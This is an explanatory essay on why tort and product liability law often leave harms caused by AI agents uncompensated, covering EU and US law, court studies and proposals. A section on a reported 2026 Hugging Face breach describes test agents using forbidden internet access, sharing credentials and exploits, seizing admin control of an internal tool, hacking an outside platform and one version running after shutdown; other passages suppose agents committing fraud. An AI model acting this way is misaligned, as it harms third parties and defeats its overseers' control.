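# Harms from AI agents that compensation law rarely covers, and what that does to developers' incentives

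## What does a victim have to show to be compensated?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, with little human direction at each step. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares ordinary software, which follows rules a programmer wrote in advance, to a vending machine that gives out a drink when someone puts in a coin and presses a button. A spam filter that learns from examples arrives at its own rules for sorting mail. An agent also acts on its results, and neither its developers nor its operators can foresee everything it will do.

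An agent usually involves three parties: a developer that trains the underlying model, a deployer that offers or runs the agent, and a user who gives it tasks. One company can be all three. The agent may harm its user or a stranger. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that an AI system played a part in the treatment.

When an AI agent causes a loss, tort law often determines whether anyone has to pay for it. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. Damages compensate the victim and also deter harm, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it. For an AI developer, much of that prevention is alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend and without wronging others. If victims cannot collect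 damages, they bear the loss themselves, and the developer has less reason to spend money on preventing the next one.

A compensation gap is a kind of harm for which the person who bears it usually cannot obtain payment from whoever caused it. Agents can cause at least five such kinds:

- pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property
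- dignitary harm, meaning injury to a person's reputation, privacy, autonomy or equal standing
- epistemic harm, meaning damage to what people know, or to the sources and habits by which they come to know it
- diffuse harm, which is large in total but small for each person, or which a whole society shares
- harm with no identifiable victim

### The steps of a claim

Suppose a letting company gives an agent control of the heating in a block of flats and tells it to cut the gas bill. During a January frost the agent turns the boilers off overnight. The pipes burst, water pours into a flat on the second floor, and the tenant wants the company to pay for a ruined sofa. The tenant's claim has to get past seven steps. (Lawyers divide them up in various ways, and the last two are matters of money more than of law, but a claim can die at any of them.)

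1. The loss is of a kind that the law recognises. A ruined sofa is property damage, which tort law covers as a matter of course. A café next door that loses a day's trade because of the flood has suffered pure economic loss, and courts mostly turn such claims away for fear of liability without limit.
2. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, which is the legal obligation to take reasonable care against causing a given kind of harm to a given kind of person. The letting company owes one to its tenants. Whether the model's developer owes one to a tenant it has never heard of is much less clear.
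3. The defendant breached that duty. The tenant might point out that the company set no minimum temperature and installed no alarm. It is not enough that the agent chose badly, because courts ask how careful the people and companies behind it were.
4. The breach caused the loss. The tenant has to show that with an alarm in place the pipes would have held, and the company may be the only party with the agent's logs.
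5. The claimant has the right to sue. The owner of the sofa does, and a neighbour who is merely outraged does not. US federal courts call this requirement standing: the claimant must show a personal injury of a kind the court can hear.
6. The loss is worth suing over. Had the pipes held, and had each tenant spent two dollars running an electric heater that night, nobody would have hired a lawyer.
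7. The defendant can pay. A letting company with no assets and no insurance is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award.

Courts often treat the first two steps as one. A judge who wants to deny compensation for a kind of loss may hold that the defendant had no duty to prevent it.

A claim must pass every step, so a small chance of failure at each one can make failure likely overall. A claimant with a 90% chance of passing each of seven independent steps would be compensated less than half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and many claims pass most of them easily. But it shows why a company may reasonably expect to pay for much less harm than it causes, even where no single rule looks harsh.

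Much of the scholarly argument about AI and tort concerns breach and causation. Many scholars think that AI systems are too opaque and unpredictable for the usual tests, and that the law therefore needs a new framework. Herbosch disagrees and thinks that solutions similar to those in medical malpractice cases will work for AI, with refinements for highly complex systems. Courts in malpractice cases have long had to decide whether a doctor's mistake caused the harm when the patient might not have recovered anyway.

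The analogy seems good but limited, because a patient who sues a doctor usually has a bodily injury and so has already passed the first step. Herbosch also observes that focusing on cars and medicine restricts the discussion mainly to physical harm, although such cases make up only a small fraction of AI applications. Even if a court resolved every question about AI and causation, the café owner could still receive no compensation.

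### The forms of liability

The tenant's claim against the letting company is in negligence, which makes a party liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care when it owes a duty of care. Three other forms of liability change one or more of the steps.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care, so the victim does not have to prove breach. US courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives. If a quarry lets an AI agent time its blasts and a rock goes through a neighbour's roof, the quarry pays for the damage, however carefully it chose and supervised the agent. Some scholars would treat AI itself as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting.

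Product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for harm that the defect causes. Suppose a household agent has a fault that makes it delete family photographs when it tidies a hard drive. Under a strict version of the rule, the family has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but not that anyone at the manufacturer was careless. US law is less generous to claimants. Judges there have disagreed about whether software is a product at all, and they commonly distinguish a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The test for a design defect is therefore close to the test for negligence. Herbosch argues that courts should class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring more AI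 failures under the strict rule.

Vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, liable for another's wrong. Suppose an employee of a removals firm tells an agent to book the clearance of a flat but carelessly gives it the wrong address, and the agent has a stranger's furniture hauled away. The employer must pay because the employee was negligent in the course of the job. Vicarious liability leaves the first four steps unchanged and mostly helps with the last, since employers tend to have more money than employees. It also requires that some person committed a wrong, so it is hard to apply when the agent made a mistake without any human carelessness.

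None of these forms, by itself, adds to the kinds of loss for which a victim can claim. For example, a legislature can impose strict liability on every developer without changing the rules on pure economic loss.

### The closed list in European law

European product liability law is a clear example because the list is written into the legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, Directive 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive and expressly extends liability without fault to software. It covers AI systems whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. An AI provider counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand. Suppliers cannot exclude their liability by contract, and a manufacturer does not pay less because a hacker exploited the defect.

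Article 6 then limits compensation to three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Only natural persons can be victims under these rules, so a company has no claim of its own. A person who suffers one of the three kinds of harm can recover all the material losses that result from it, and also damages for pain and suffering to the extent national law allows. For example, a warehouse worker injured by a defective agent can recover a month's lost pay. If the agent instead cancels the worker's shifts by mistake, the same lost pay is pure economic loss, which the worker can't recover under this law.

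According to the preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) summarizes the rule for businesses, saying that whoever sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. Damage to property and private data is also covered. The list of compensable harms limits only these no-fault claims, so victims keep any rights they have under contract, data protection law and national tort law.

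The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. A laptop used for both work and home is covered property, but a spreadsheet that holds both client invoices and the household budget counts as professional data, and its owner recovers nothing if it is lost. The reason given in the preamble is the "potential risk of litigation in an excessive number of cases". Even when files are purely private, their owner may get nothing if they can be restored from a backup at no cost.

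The Directive also does not treat information as a product, so the contents of an e-book, for example, fall outside product liability. An agent both acts and informs, often in the same task, and courts will have to decide whether product liability covers its harmful advice.

The Directive makes it much easier for victims to prove their case, though they must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. According to the text published in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, an online collection of statutes, a court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, but the manufacturer can try to rebut this. Courts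 must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that still controls the software cannot avoid liability by showing that the software defect appeared after release.

One defence could matter a good deal for agents. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and developers of systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict will presumably try this defence. Still, most of the Directive's changes for AI make breach and causation easier to prove, while the exclusions apply at the first step.

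The new rules govern products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states must also pass their own laws to give the new Directive effect, and not all are ready. The German parliament passed its law in October 2026 (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

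### Which claims reach US courts

The United States has no comparable list, so the pattern there has to be inferred from court cases. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched the US government's public repository of federal court opinions for those that mention artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. Their last search, in April 2026, found 727. One researcher read them all and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute, the earliest from 2006. The team developed its categories by hand on batches of ten opinions, used the language model GPT-5 to sort the rest, and checked a random 50 by hand. Agreement on the topic of the dispute was high (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

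The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in litigation, typically by someone who had filed papers that a chatbot wrote. Another 135 concerned intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, 43 data protection, 22 discrimination and civil rights, and 18 competition. Only 38, including some on criminal charges, rested mainly on tort or similar identifiable harms. That is 7 percent of the total, or 11 percent excluding the cases about AI in litigation.

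Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI going wrong. The kinds of harm in the two hardly match. Failures and safety limitations of AI systems made up 26 percent of the recorded incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale made up another 8.5 percent. Neither group had a clear counterpart among the opinions. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance accounted for 15 percent of incidents but 4 percent of opinions. Intellectual property was the subject of 135 opinions, but only two incidents were even loosely related to it.

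They attribute this to claimants suing where existing law gives them grounds to. For example, Illinois has a statute that lets individuals sue over the collection of their facial geometry without consent, and 23 of the 25 opinions on biometric identification involved privacy. The people in those cases did not necessarily suffer more than the targets of a disinformation campaign, but they had a statute to sue under.

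The study is good evidence that the available statutes shape which AI disputes reach a written federal decision, but it can't be used to estimate what fraction of AI harm goes uncompensated. Tort in the United States is mostly state law, and many tort suits never enter federal court, so the count of 38 surely understates how often people bring tort claims over AI. Settled cases often produce no written opinion. A single coder matched the incident categories to the legal ones, and Yu and Hutson acknowledge that some technologies may be too new for their harms to have reached federal courts. Their list of technologies also has no separate entry for agents.

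### Gaps that somebody chose

Legislatures and courts chose to create some compensation gaps and gave reasons for them. One is the European exclusion of professional data. Another is the Directive's exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which its drafters included to avoid hampering research and innovation. In the United States, Congress passed Section 230, which shields online platforms from much liability for what other people post. Yu and Hutson describe *Force v. Facebook*, in which a federal appeals court held that the statute barred claims over algorithmic recommendations of content linked to terrorist attacks, so the court never had to decide whether the algorithm had done any harm.

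Other gaps were not deliberate. If a company takes two dollars each from a million people, each victim has little reason to sue because a lawyer costs more than two dollars. Negligence law generally requires actual harm to an actual claimant, so a near miss produces no lawsuit, however alarming it was. The gap for insolvent defendants is partly deliberate, because the Directive's drafters foresaw it and allowed member states to set up compensation schemes without requiring them to.

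Anyone who wants to close a gap that the drafters chose has to answer their reason for it, and agents can strengthen the arguments on both sides. An agent that does office work will mostly destroy professional data, so excluding that data leaves much of the harm it can do uncompensated. But paying for that damage could also bring the flood of lawsuits the drafters feared. If nobody chose the gap, there may be no such reason to answer, and the practical difficulty is finding a claimant, or a way of collecting that costs less than the loss.

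The European Commission proposed going further with a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents.

The table below gives the step at which a claim for each kind of harm usually fails. Even a successful claim does not compensate the victim if the defendant cannot pay.

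| Kind of harm | Example with an agent | Step at which the claim usually fails | Did anyone choose the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure economic loss | An agent's error shuts down a supplier's website, and shops that depend on it lose a day's sales | Duty of care; under the EU Directive, recognised kind of loss | Yes |
| Dignitary harm | An agent sends a person's medical history to strangers | Recognised kind of loss under the EU Directive; often the right to sue in US federal courts | Partly |
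| Epistemic harm | Agents fill a reference site with plausible errors | Recognised kind of loss | Partly |
| Diffuse harm | An agent overcharges a million customers by two dollars each | A loss worth suing over | Mostly not |
| Harm with no identifiable victim | An agent's near miss exposes the public to a serious risk that does not materialise | The right to sue, since nobody can show a personal injury | Mostly not |

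## Can anyone be liable for an act that would be a wrong if a person had done it?

Whether an act is fraud, harassment or hacking depends partly on the wrongdoer's state of mind. A US court will generally find fraud only if the defendant knew a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant the victim to rely on it. Liability for outrageous conduct that causes severe distress requires intent or recklessness. Hacking statutes mostly apply to someone who knowingly or intentionally gets into a computer without permission.

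An AI agent can do the outward part of an intentional wrong, such as lying to a customer to make a sale or logging in with a stolen password. But an agent is not a legal person, so the victim can't sue it, and the people at the developer typically didn't intend the wrong. When nobody meant any harm, a victim usually falls back on negligence. Negligence law generally covers physical injury and property damage, but it covers financial loss and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so this claim often fails too. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls this the remedial black-hole problem.

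Before AI agents, the arrangement left few fraud victims without a claim, because there was always a person who had committed the fraud, even if that person had already spent the money.

### A fraud without a fraudster

Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. The consumer might sue the developer for fraud, but nobody there made the false statement or knew about it. If she sues for negligence instead, she can perhaps show that the developer skipped obvious tests and that the fraud was foreseeable. But courts recognise a duty to protect people from purely financial loss only in special cases, such as when the defendant invited the claimant to rely on it, and an ordinary consumer seldom has that kind of relationship with a developer.

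Ramakrishnan compares the developer with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and starts saying plausible things about the markets, and a listener buys stock on its advice and loses money. The listener has no claim, however foreseeable the loss was. Under existing negligence doctrine, a court would treat the developer of a fraudulent agent like the parrot's owner, although most people would think their positions are very different.

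His other main case is a chatbot that behaves in a highly sexualised way toward an underage user, who suffers severe distress but no physical injury. American courts allow negligence claims for emotional harm alone in only a few situations, such as when someone sees a close relative killed, narrowly escapes injury, or learns that an undertaker has mishandled a relative's body. They rarely allow such a claim just because someone was distressed by using a product. In 2011 a New Jersey court held that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians who suffered distress after eating meat in its food.

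The same problem arises with personal liberty. If a shop's AI security agent locks an innocent customer inside because its developer failed to test it, the customer may have no claim against the developer. Most common-law courts protect people only against intentional false imprisonment.

Other law sometimes fills the gap that these examples show in the general law of negligence. The defrauded consumer may have a contract with the business that used the sales agent. A 2025 California statute lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The gap is widest for people who have no dealings with any company behind the agent and no special statute to rely on.

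### Treating the agent as an employee

An employer often has to pay for an employee's fraud, even if it knew nothing about it. This vicarious liability requires an underlying tort, so it does not extend to a developer or user whose AI agent commits fraud. The agent has no legal duties to break and therefore has not committed a tort.

Supporters reply that a court can instead ask whether the AI system's act would be a tort if the system were a legal person. Ramakrishnan describes proposals, including one by the legal scholar Anat Lior, to hold users and developers liable when it would be. This reply seems good for intentional wrongs, and Ramakrishnan largely accepts it there. If an agent hires a hitman in pursuit of some goal, he sees little difficulty in saying that it intended to, whether or not it is conscious.

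The hypothetical is much harder to apply to carelessness. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same diagnostic model. If a court judges the model by the error rate of competent doctors, it can never find the model negligent, because the doctors make the same errors. If a general-purpose household assistant malfunctions and burns the house down, there may be no group of humans or machines to compare it with.

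Even for intentional wrongs, the rules on employers' liability can leave a victim without a claim. An employer is not liable for something an employee does independently, with no purpose of serving the employer. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and along the way it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. A court would have to extend the employer rule considerably to hold the user or developer liable.

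The rule also fits badly when a developer lets anyone download a model. Once somebody else runs the model, it no longer acts on the developer's behalf, just as a young person trained by a charity does not act for the charity in a later job. The testing firm that missed the fault and the company that supplied bad training data were never in the position of an employer either.

Ramakrishnan also worries about incentives. To prevent misuse of a model's hacking skills, a developer could train it to refuse suspicious requests, or check users' identities and give approved users a model that complies readily. If liability depends on whether the model itself behaved reasonably, the developer has a reason to prefer training it to refuse, even when identity checks would prevent more harm.

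### A duty not to release a fraudster

Ramakrishnan would therefore still base liability on the developer's own carelessness, but would have courts recognise a further duty to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a comparable human did it. In the sales case, the consumer would have to show that the agent's conduct had the elements of fraud, that she reasonably relied on what it told her, and that a careful developer would have prevented the conduct. She would not have to show that anyone at the developer meant to cheat her.

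The duty is narrow on purpose. A general duty not to cause severe distress could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that users had become attached to. Some users described something like grief when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025. A general duty not to enable fraud could make a programming teacher liable if a student later steals money online.

Proving carelessness may still be expensive, because many of the experts who understand these systems have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself when an agent does something that would be seriously unlawful for a human. If the developer persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care, the victim would still receive nothing.

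One of his arguments for the new duty is that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour and should not be able to deny the responsibility. But, as he acknowledges, a victim could struggle to show that she relied on those promises, which courts normally require. His argument that the developer made the agent, including its tendency to deceive, whereas an employer only hires someone, seems more persuasive.

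Courts could also build on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded a third party, although the loss was purely financial. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud. A developer whose own tests reveal deception by its AI agent is in a similar position, but the comparison is weaker if careful tests reveal none. The bank's employee was also a person who could commit fraud in the legal sense, so the court did not have to decide what to do when nobody has committed fraud.

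### Making the agent's conduct somebody's conduct

A more radical option would give agents legal duties of their own. *Law-Following AI* (2025), which Ramakrishnan wrote with Cullen O'Keefe, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, explores the idea that the law might treat AI agents as able to commit legal wrongs in certain contexts. Vicarious liability requires a tort by the agent, and this change would supply one. It would not by itself compensate anyone, because an agent normally has no money of its own. A legislature would still have to decide which person or company pays when the agent breaks its duty, and many of the difficulties with the employment rules would return.

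Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues more simply that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. A company that would be liable for a human writer's inaccurate summaries should also be liable for an AI's. Otherwise businesses could escape responsibility by replacing their staff with software, which would give them a strong and rather perverse incentive to do so. Schneier mentions a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own promise of a discount. In June 2026 a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries, reasoning that they express the company's own business activities.

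Both cases concern inaccurate statements that a company made through its own service. If a chatbot's words count as the airline's, then the airline made the statement. But a fraud victim also has to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false. If no employee knew, a court would have to decide whether something inside the agent can count as the company's knowledge. A court might well say yes under Schneier's principle, but neither case establishes that it can.

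### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform more than 18 million developers use to share AI models, data and code. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said two of its models were involved (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). Models from Anthropic also breached outside organisations during tests. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, observes that the law would be clear if a person had done this.

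Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, use OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct what happened:

- On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet in ways the company did not allow. The team did not shut it down.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. About 1,200 agents had turned an internal tool into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including credentials and ways to exploit software. Staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
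- On 5 July another alert revealed that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the same internal tool. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- From 10 to 13 July, 700 of the agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. They extracted files and exposed credentials for its live systems.
- On 20 July OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. It shut down the research models on 23 July but found one version still running on 29 July.

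Hugging Face lost control of confidential files and credentials and had to work out what the agents had done. Some of its users were also victims. The agents downloaded private code and data hosted on the platform, and some of it became public, according to *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026). The size of the loss is uncertain. A report on the incident by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, did not cover the extent of the security compromise.

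Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical very close to this case, in which a model repeatedly gets into a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. Ordinary tort law gives the company no claim for that money. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and Intel spent time trying to block them. California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim for interference with its computers because the emails had not damaged the computers or impaired their functioning. Product liability would not help Hugging Face either, since OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not sold or distributed them.

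Hacking statutes do cover this kind of loss. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim can sue for the cost of responding to a break-in if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Section 502 of California's Penal Code lets a system's owner recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered it. But the federal provisions on unauthorised access generally require the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, and Congress expressly ruled out claims under the Act for negligent software design. The California law covers someone who knowingly accesses a system without permission or causes others to access it. Hugging Face would therefore need to show more than careless testing.

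A lawsuit in San Francisco may test when a developer is liable for what its AI agents do. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. The suit alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access to Hugging Face with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, it alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

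The timeline gives LASST a fairly good argument that OpenAI's staff knew the agents were breaking rules before the tests resumed on 7 July. There is less evidence that anyone knew the agents would break into Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not confirm its models' involvement until a week after the intrusion ended. The outcome may depend on whether the court requires proof that staff knew of this intrusion, or only that they knew the agents were likely to break into something.

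Even a complete victory for LASST would not compensate Hugging Face. The nonprofit is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, on the basis that it had to divert work and resources to the incident, and wants a court order to prevent further hacking. Private parties can obtain such orders and the return of money or property under that law, but not damages.

Users whose code the agents copied might have a better claim under copyright law, which does not require intent to infringe. But courts often ask whether the defendant itself did the copying, and it is uncertain whether an agent's copying counts as its developer's. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

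Nguyen and colleagues think that talk of "rogue" agents helps OpenAI by making ordinary management failures look like a novel puzzle. People at OpenAI set the agents' goals, loosened the rules for certain workloads and chose to resume the tests. This argument seems right about breach, because a jury can decide whether it was reasonable to resume on 7 July without a theory of machine intention. But negligence also requires a duty of care. Unless a court adopted something like Ramakrishnan's proposal, OpenAI could have been careless at every step and still owe Hugging Face nothing in negligence for the cost of its investigation.

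### Is existing law enough?

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues, partly on economic grounds, for adjusting negligence and product liability rather than replacing them. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and they can spread the cost through their prices. He would hold users responsible when they understand a tool's limits and ignore them, like a doctor who treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis.

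Herbosch and Ramakrishnan disagree less than they seem to, because both would build on existing doctrine and make developers responsible for their own carelessness. Herbosch's adjustments, however, mostly concern how to classify defects and prove causation. They would help a tenant whose property an agent destroyed, but would not give the defrauded consumer or the distressed child a claim, because the developer owes them no duty. Herbosch does accept that courts may have to put more emphasis on the agent's own behaviour as AI becomes more capable. Ramakrishnan's duty would already do this, since it depends on whether the agent did something that would be wrong for a human.

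### What California's AB 316 changes

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot raise the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision and describes how LASST relies on it.

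AB 316 helps most when the victim's claim is already nearly complete. If the letting company whose agent turned off the boilers were in California, it could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The tenant would still have to prove carelessness, but the company would clearly owe a duty of care, and the loss would clearly be of a kind the law compensates.

The defrauded consumer gains much less. The developer can win without blaming the agent, by arguing that it owed her no duty to prevent a purely financial loss and that nobody on its staff knew about the lie. Both arguments deny things she has to prove, and AB 316 does not relieve her of proving them. She might object that "nobody here knew" is another way of saying that the agent acted autonomously. A court could be sympathetic, but it would be reading a good deal into a provision about defences.

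LASST seems to want a broad reading of AB 316. It argues in its complaint that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm and "is thus responsible". If courts agreed, AB 316 would make the agent's acts, and perhaps its apparent intentions, the company's own. That would close much of the liability gap in California. On a narrower reading, which fits the quoted words better, a victim would still have to establish the required state of mind, a duty if the claim is in negligence, and a recognised kind of loss.

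AB 316 also helps only victims who can find a defendant. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) argues that corporate liability does not cover AI agents with no owner. Suppose somebody downloads a free model, sets it up as an agent on rented servers under a false name, and abandons it. If the agent later defrauds a stranger, the model's original developer may be the only company the stranger can identify. AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the developer could still argue that it took reasonable care and had no duty to protect the stranger's money.

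## Can a stranger recover money lost through an agent's error?

A stranger, meaning someone who has no contract with the agent's developer or deployer, usually can't recover the money if the agent simply made a mistake and the stranger lost nothing else. A customer can at least argue about what the contract promised. Courts in the United States, England and Germany mostly hold that nobody owes a stranger a duty to prevent purely financial loss, even if the company was careless and could easily have predicted the loss.

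Software agents cause a lot of this kind of loss because they mostly act on accounts, records and online services. The Solicitors Journal mentions agents that call the wrong tool, exceed their permissions or execute a bad trade. These errors can lose people money without injuring anyone or damaging anything. A lorry that crashes into a bridge can injure people and damage cars as well as cutting off trade to businesses on the far side, but when an agent takes a website offline, nearly all the victims have purely financial losses.

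The journal found no court case directly about an AI agent's errors, so the law has to come from older cases about ships, accountants and power cables.

### A propeller, a balance sheet and a power cable

In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Company v. Flint* (1927), charterers had hired a steamship, and its owners sent it to a dry dock for routine work. The yard negligently damaged a propeller, and the charterers lost the use of the ship for two weeks. They didn't have to pay for the ship while it was in dock, so their loss was the profit from using it. They won in both lower courts, but the US Supreme Court reversed because the yard had damaged the owners' property, and the charterers' contract with the owners did not give them a claim of their own against the yard.

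Cardozo (1931) gave the best-known reason for limiting such claims in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. Accountants had certified a balance sheet that showed an insolvent importer as solvent, and a company that relied on it lost money it lent to the importer. Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, held that the lender could not sue the accountants for negligence, reasoning that a thoughtless slip might otherwise expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud.

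The English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973) shows exactly where the line falls. Contractors digging up a road negligently cut the cable that supplied a steel factory. One batch of metal, called a melt, was in the furnace at the time, and the factory lost the chance to process four more. It claimed for three losses:

| Loss | Amount | Did the factory recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage to the melt in the furnace | £368 | Yes |
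| Profit on that melt | £400 | Yes |
| Profit on the four melts it could not process | £1,767 | No |

The factory therefore received £768 of its £2,535, or about 30%. The court allowed lost profit only where it followed from physical damage. If the furnace had been empty when the power failed, the factory would have received nothing.

So it matters what counts as damage. In 1973 a German appeal court held that nobody had interfered with an owner's property when metal solidified in a power cut but could be melted again. If courts reasoned the same way about data, a company with good backups would have a weaker claim when an agent scrambled its records.

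### The gas leak

The leading modern American statement of the rule is the California Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019). A storage site near Los Angeles had leaked some 100,000 tons of natural gas over four months. About 15,000 people moved out of the area, and local businesses, including a day care and a taekwondo school, lost many of their customers. The businesses that sued did not claim any injury or property damage. The court held that the gas company owed them no duty to guard against their losses.

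The court could not find a sensible limit on who could recover. The businesses proposed to include everyone within five miles of the leak, but the court saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and not one at 5.1 miles. A supplier ten miles away might have lost just as much, and so might an employee who lived outside the area. The losses had no obvious end date either, since the businesses said that trade would never fully recover while the site remained in use. Cuéllar admitted that the rule can produce unfair results and called it "the least-worst rule out there".

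Only New Jersey's supreme court had clearly allowed strangers to recover purely financial losses. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), it let an airline sue for income lost when a railway fire closed an airport terminal for twelve hours. The court limited such claims to a particularly foreseeable class of victims, whose type, approximate number and likely losses the defendant could have known in advance. Other courts have almost unanimously declined to follow the decision.

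Cuéllar also thought the gas company still had strong reasons to be careful. It told the court that some 50,000 people had claimed for property damage in other lawsuits, that it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures, and that it had agreed to pay local authorities another $120 million. This argument is much weaker for agents, because if an agent's error takes a service offline without damaging anyone's property, there may be no other victims whose claims would make the company behind the agent careful.

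### Germany and France

German law reaches a similar result by listing what it protects. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code (BGB) covers life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not a person's wealth in general. Germany's highest civil court, the BGH (1977), applied it to a case in which a contractor's digger cut a power cable and left a business without electricity for 32 minutes. The business had to pay 1,385 employees who could not work, and it could not recover their wages from the contractor.

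The business's lawyers had tried several ways around the list. German courts protect an established business as a kind of right, but only against interference closely connected with that business, and this cable served other customers too. A building regulation required contractors to safeguard cables, but its purpose was not to protect customers' income. The business also could not rely on the contract between the contractor and the water authority. This was so even though its manager had explained at a meeting on site how vital the cable was, and the contractor had been told to dig there by hand. A company that warned a developer how much it depended on an online service would probably also fail to recover its losses.

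French law has no such list. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair it, and financial loss counts as damage. French courts limit claims mainly by requiring the damage to be certain and a direct result of the fault. They therefore face many of the questions that troubled the California court, but answer them claim by claim. This system has lasted a long time, which suggests that the fear of endless lawsuits is somewhat exaggerated, although a claimant with a remote loss may still lose.

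The new EU Product Liability Directive leaves this difference in place because it does not cover pure economic loss. Wagner (2024) observes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that national law will have to fill the gaps in the Directive. If an agent's error causes a French hotel and a German hotel to lose the same number of bookings, the French hotel could have a realistic claim and the German one none.

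### Do the reasons for the rule apply to agents?

Agents weaken the worry about indeterminate liability in one way, though they strengthen it in another. A hotel booking service has records of which hotels it lists, how many bookings each usually gets on a Saturday in May, and when an outage began and ended. These would make it easier to identify victims and check their claims. Lord Denning, who gave the leading judgment in *Spartan Steel*, worried that a factory might blame a power cut for idling a machine it would not have used anyway. The California court expressly left open whether its line-drawing problems also arise in cyberspace.

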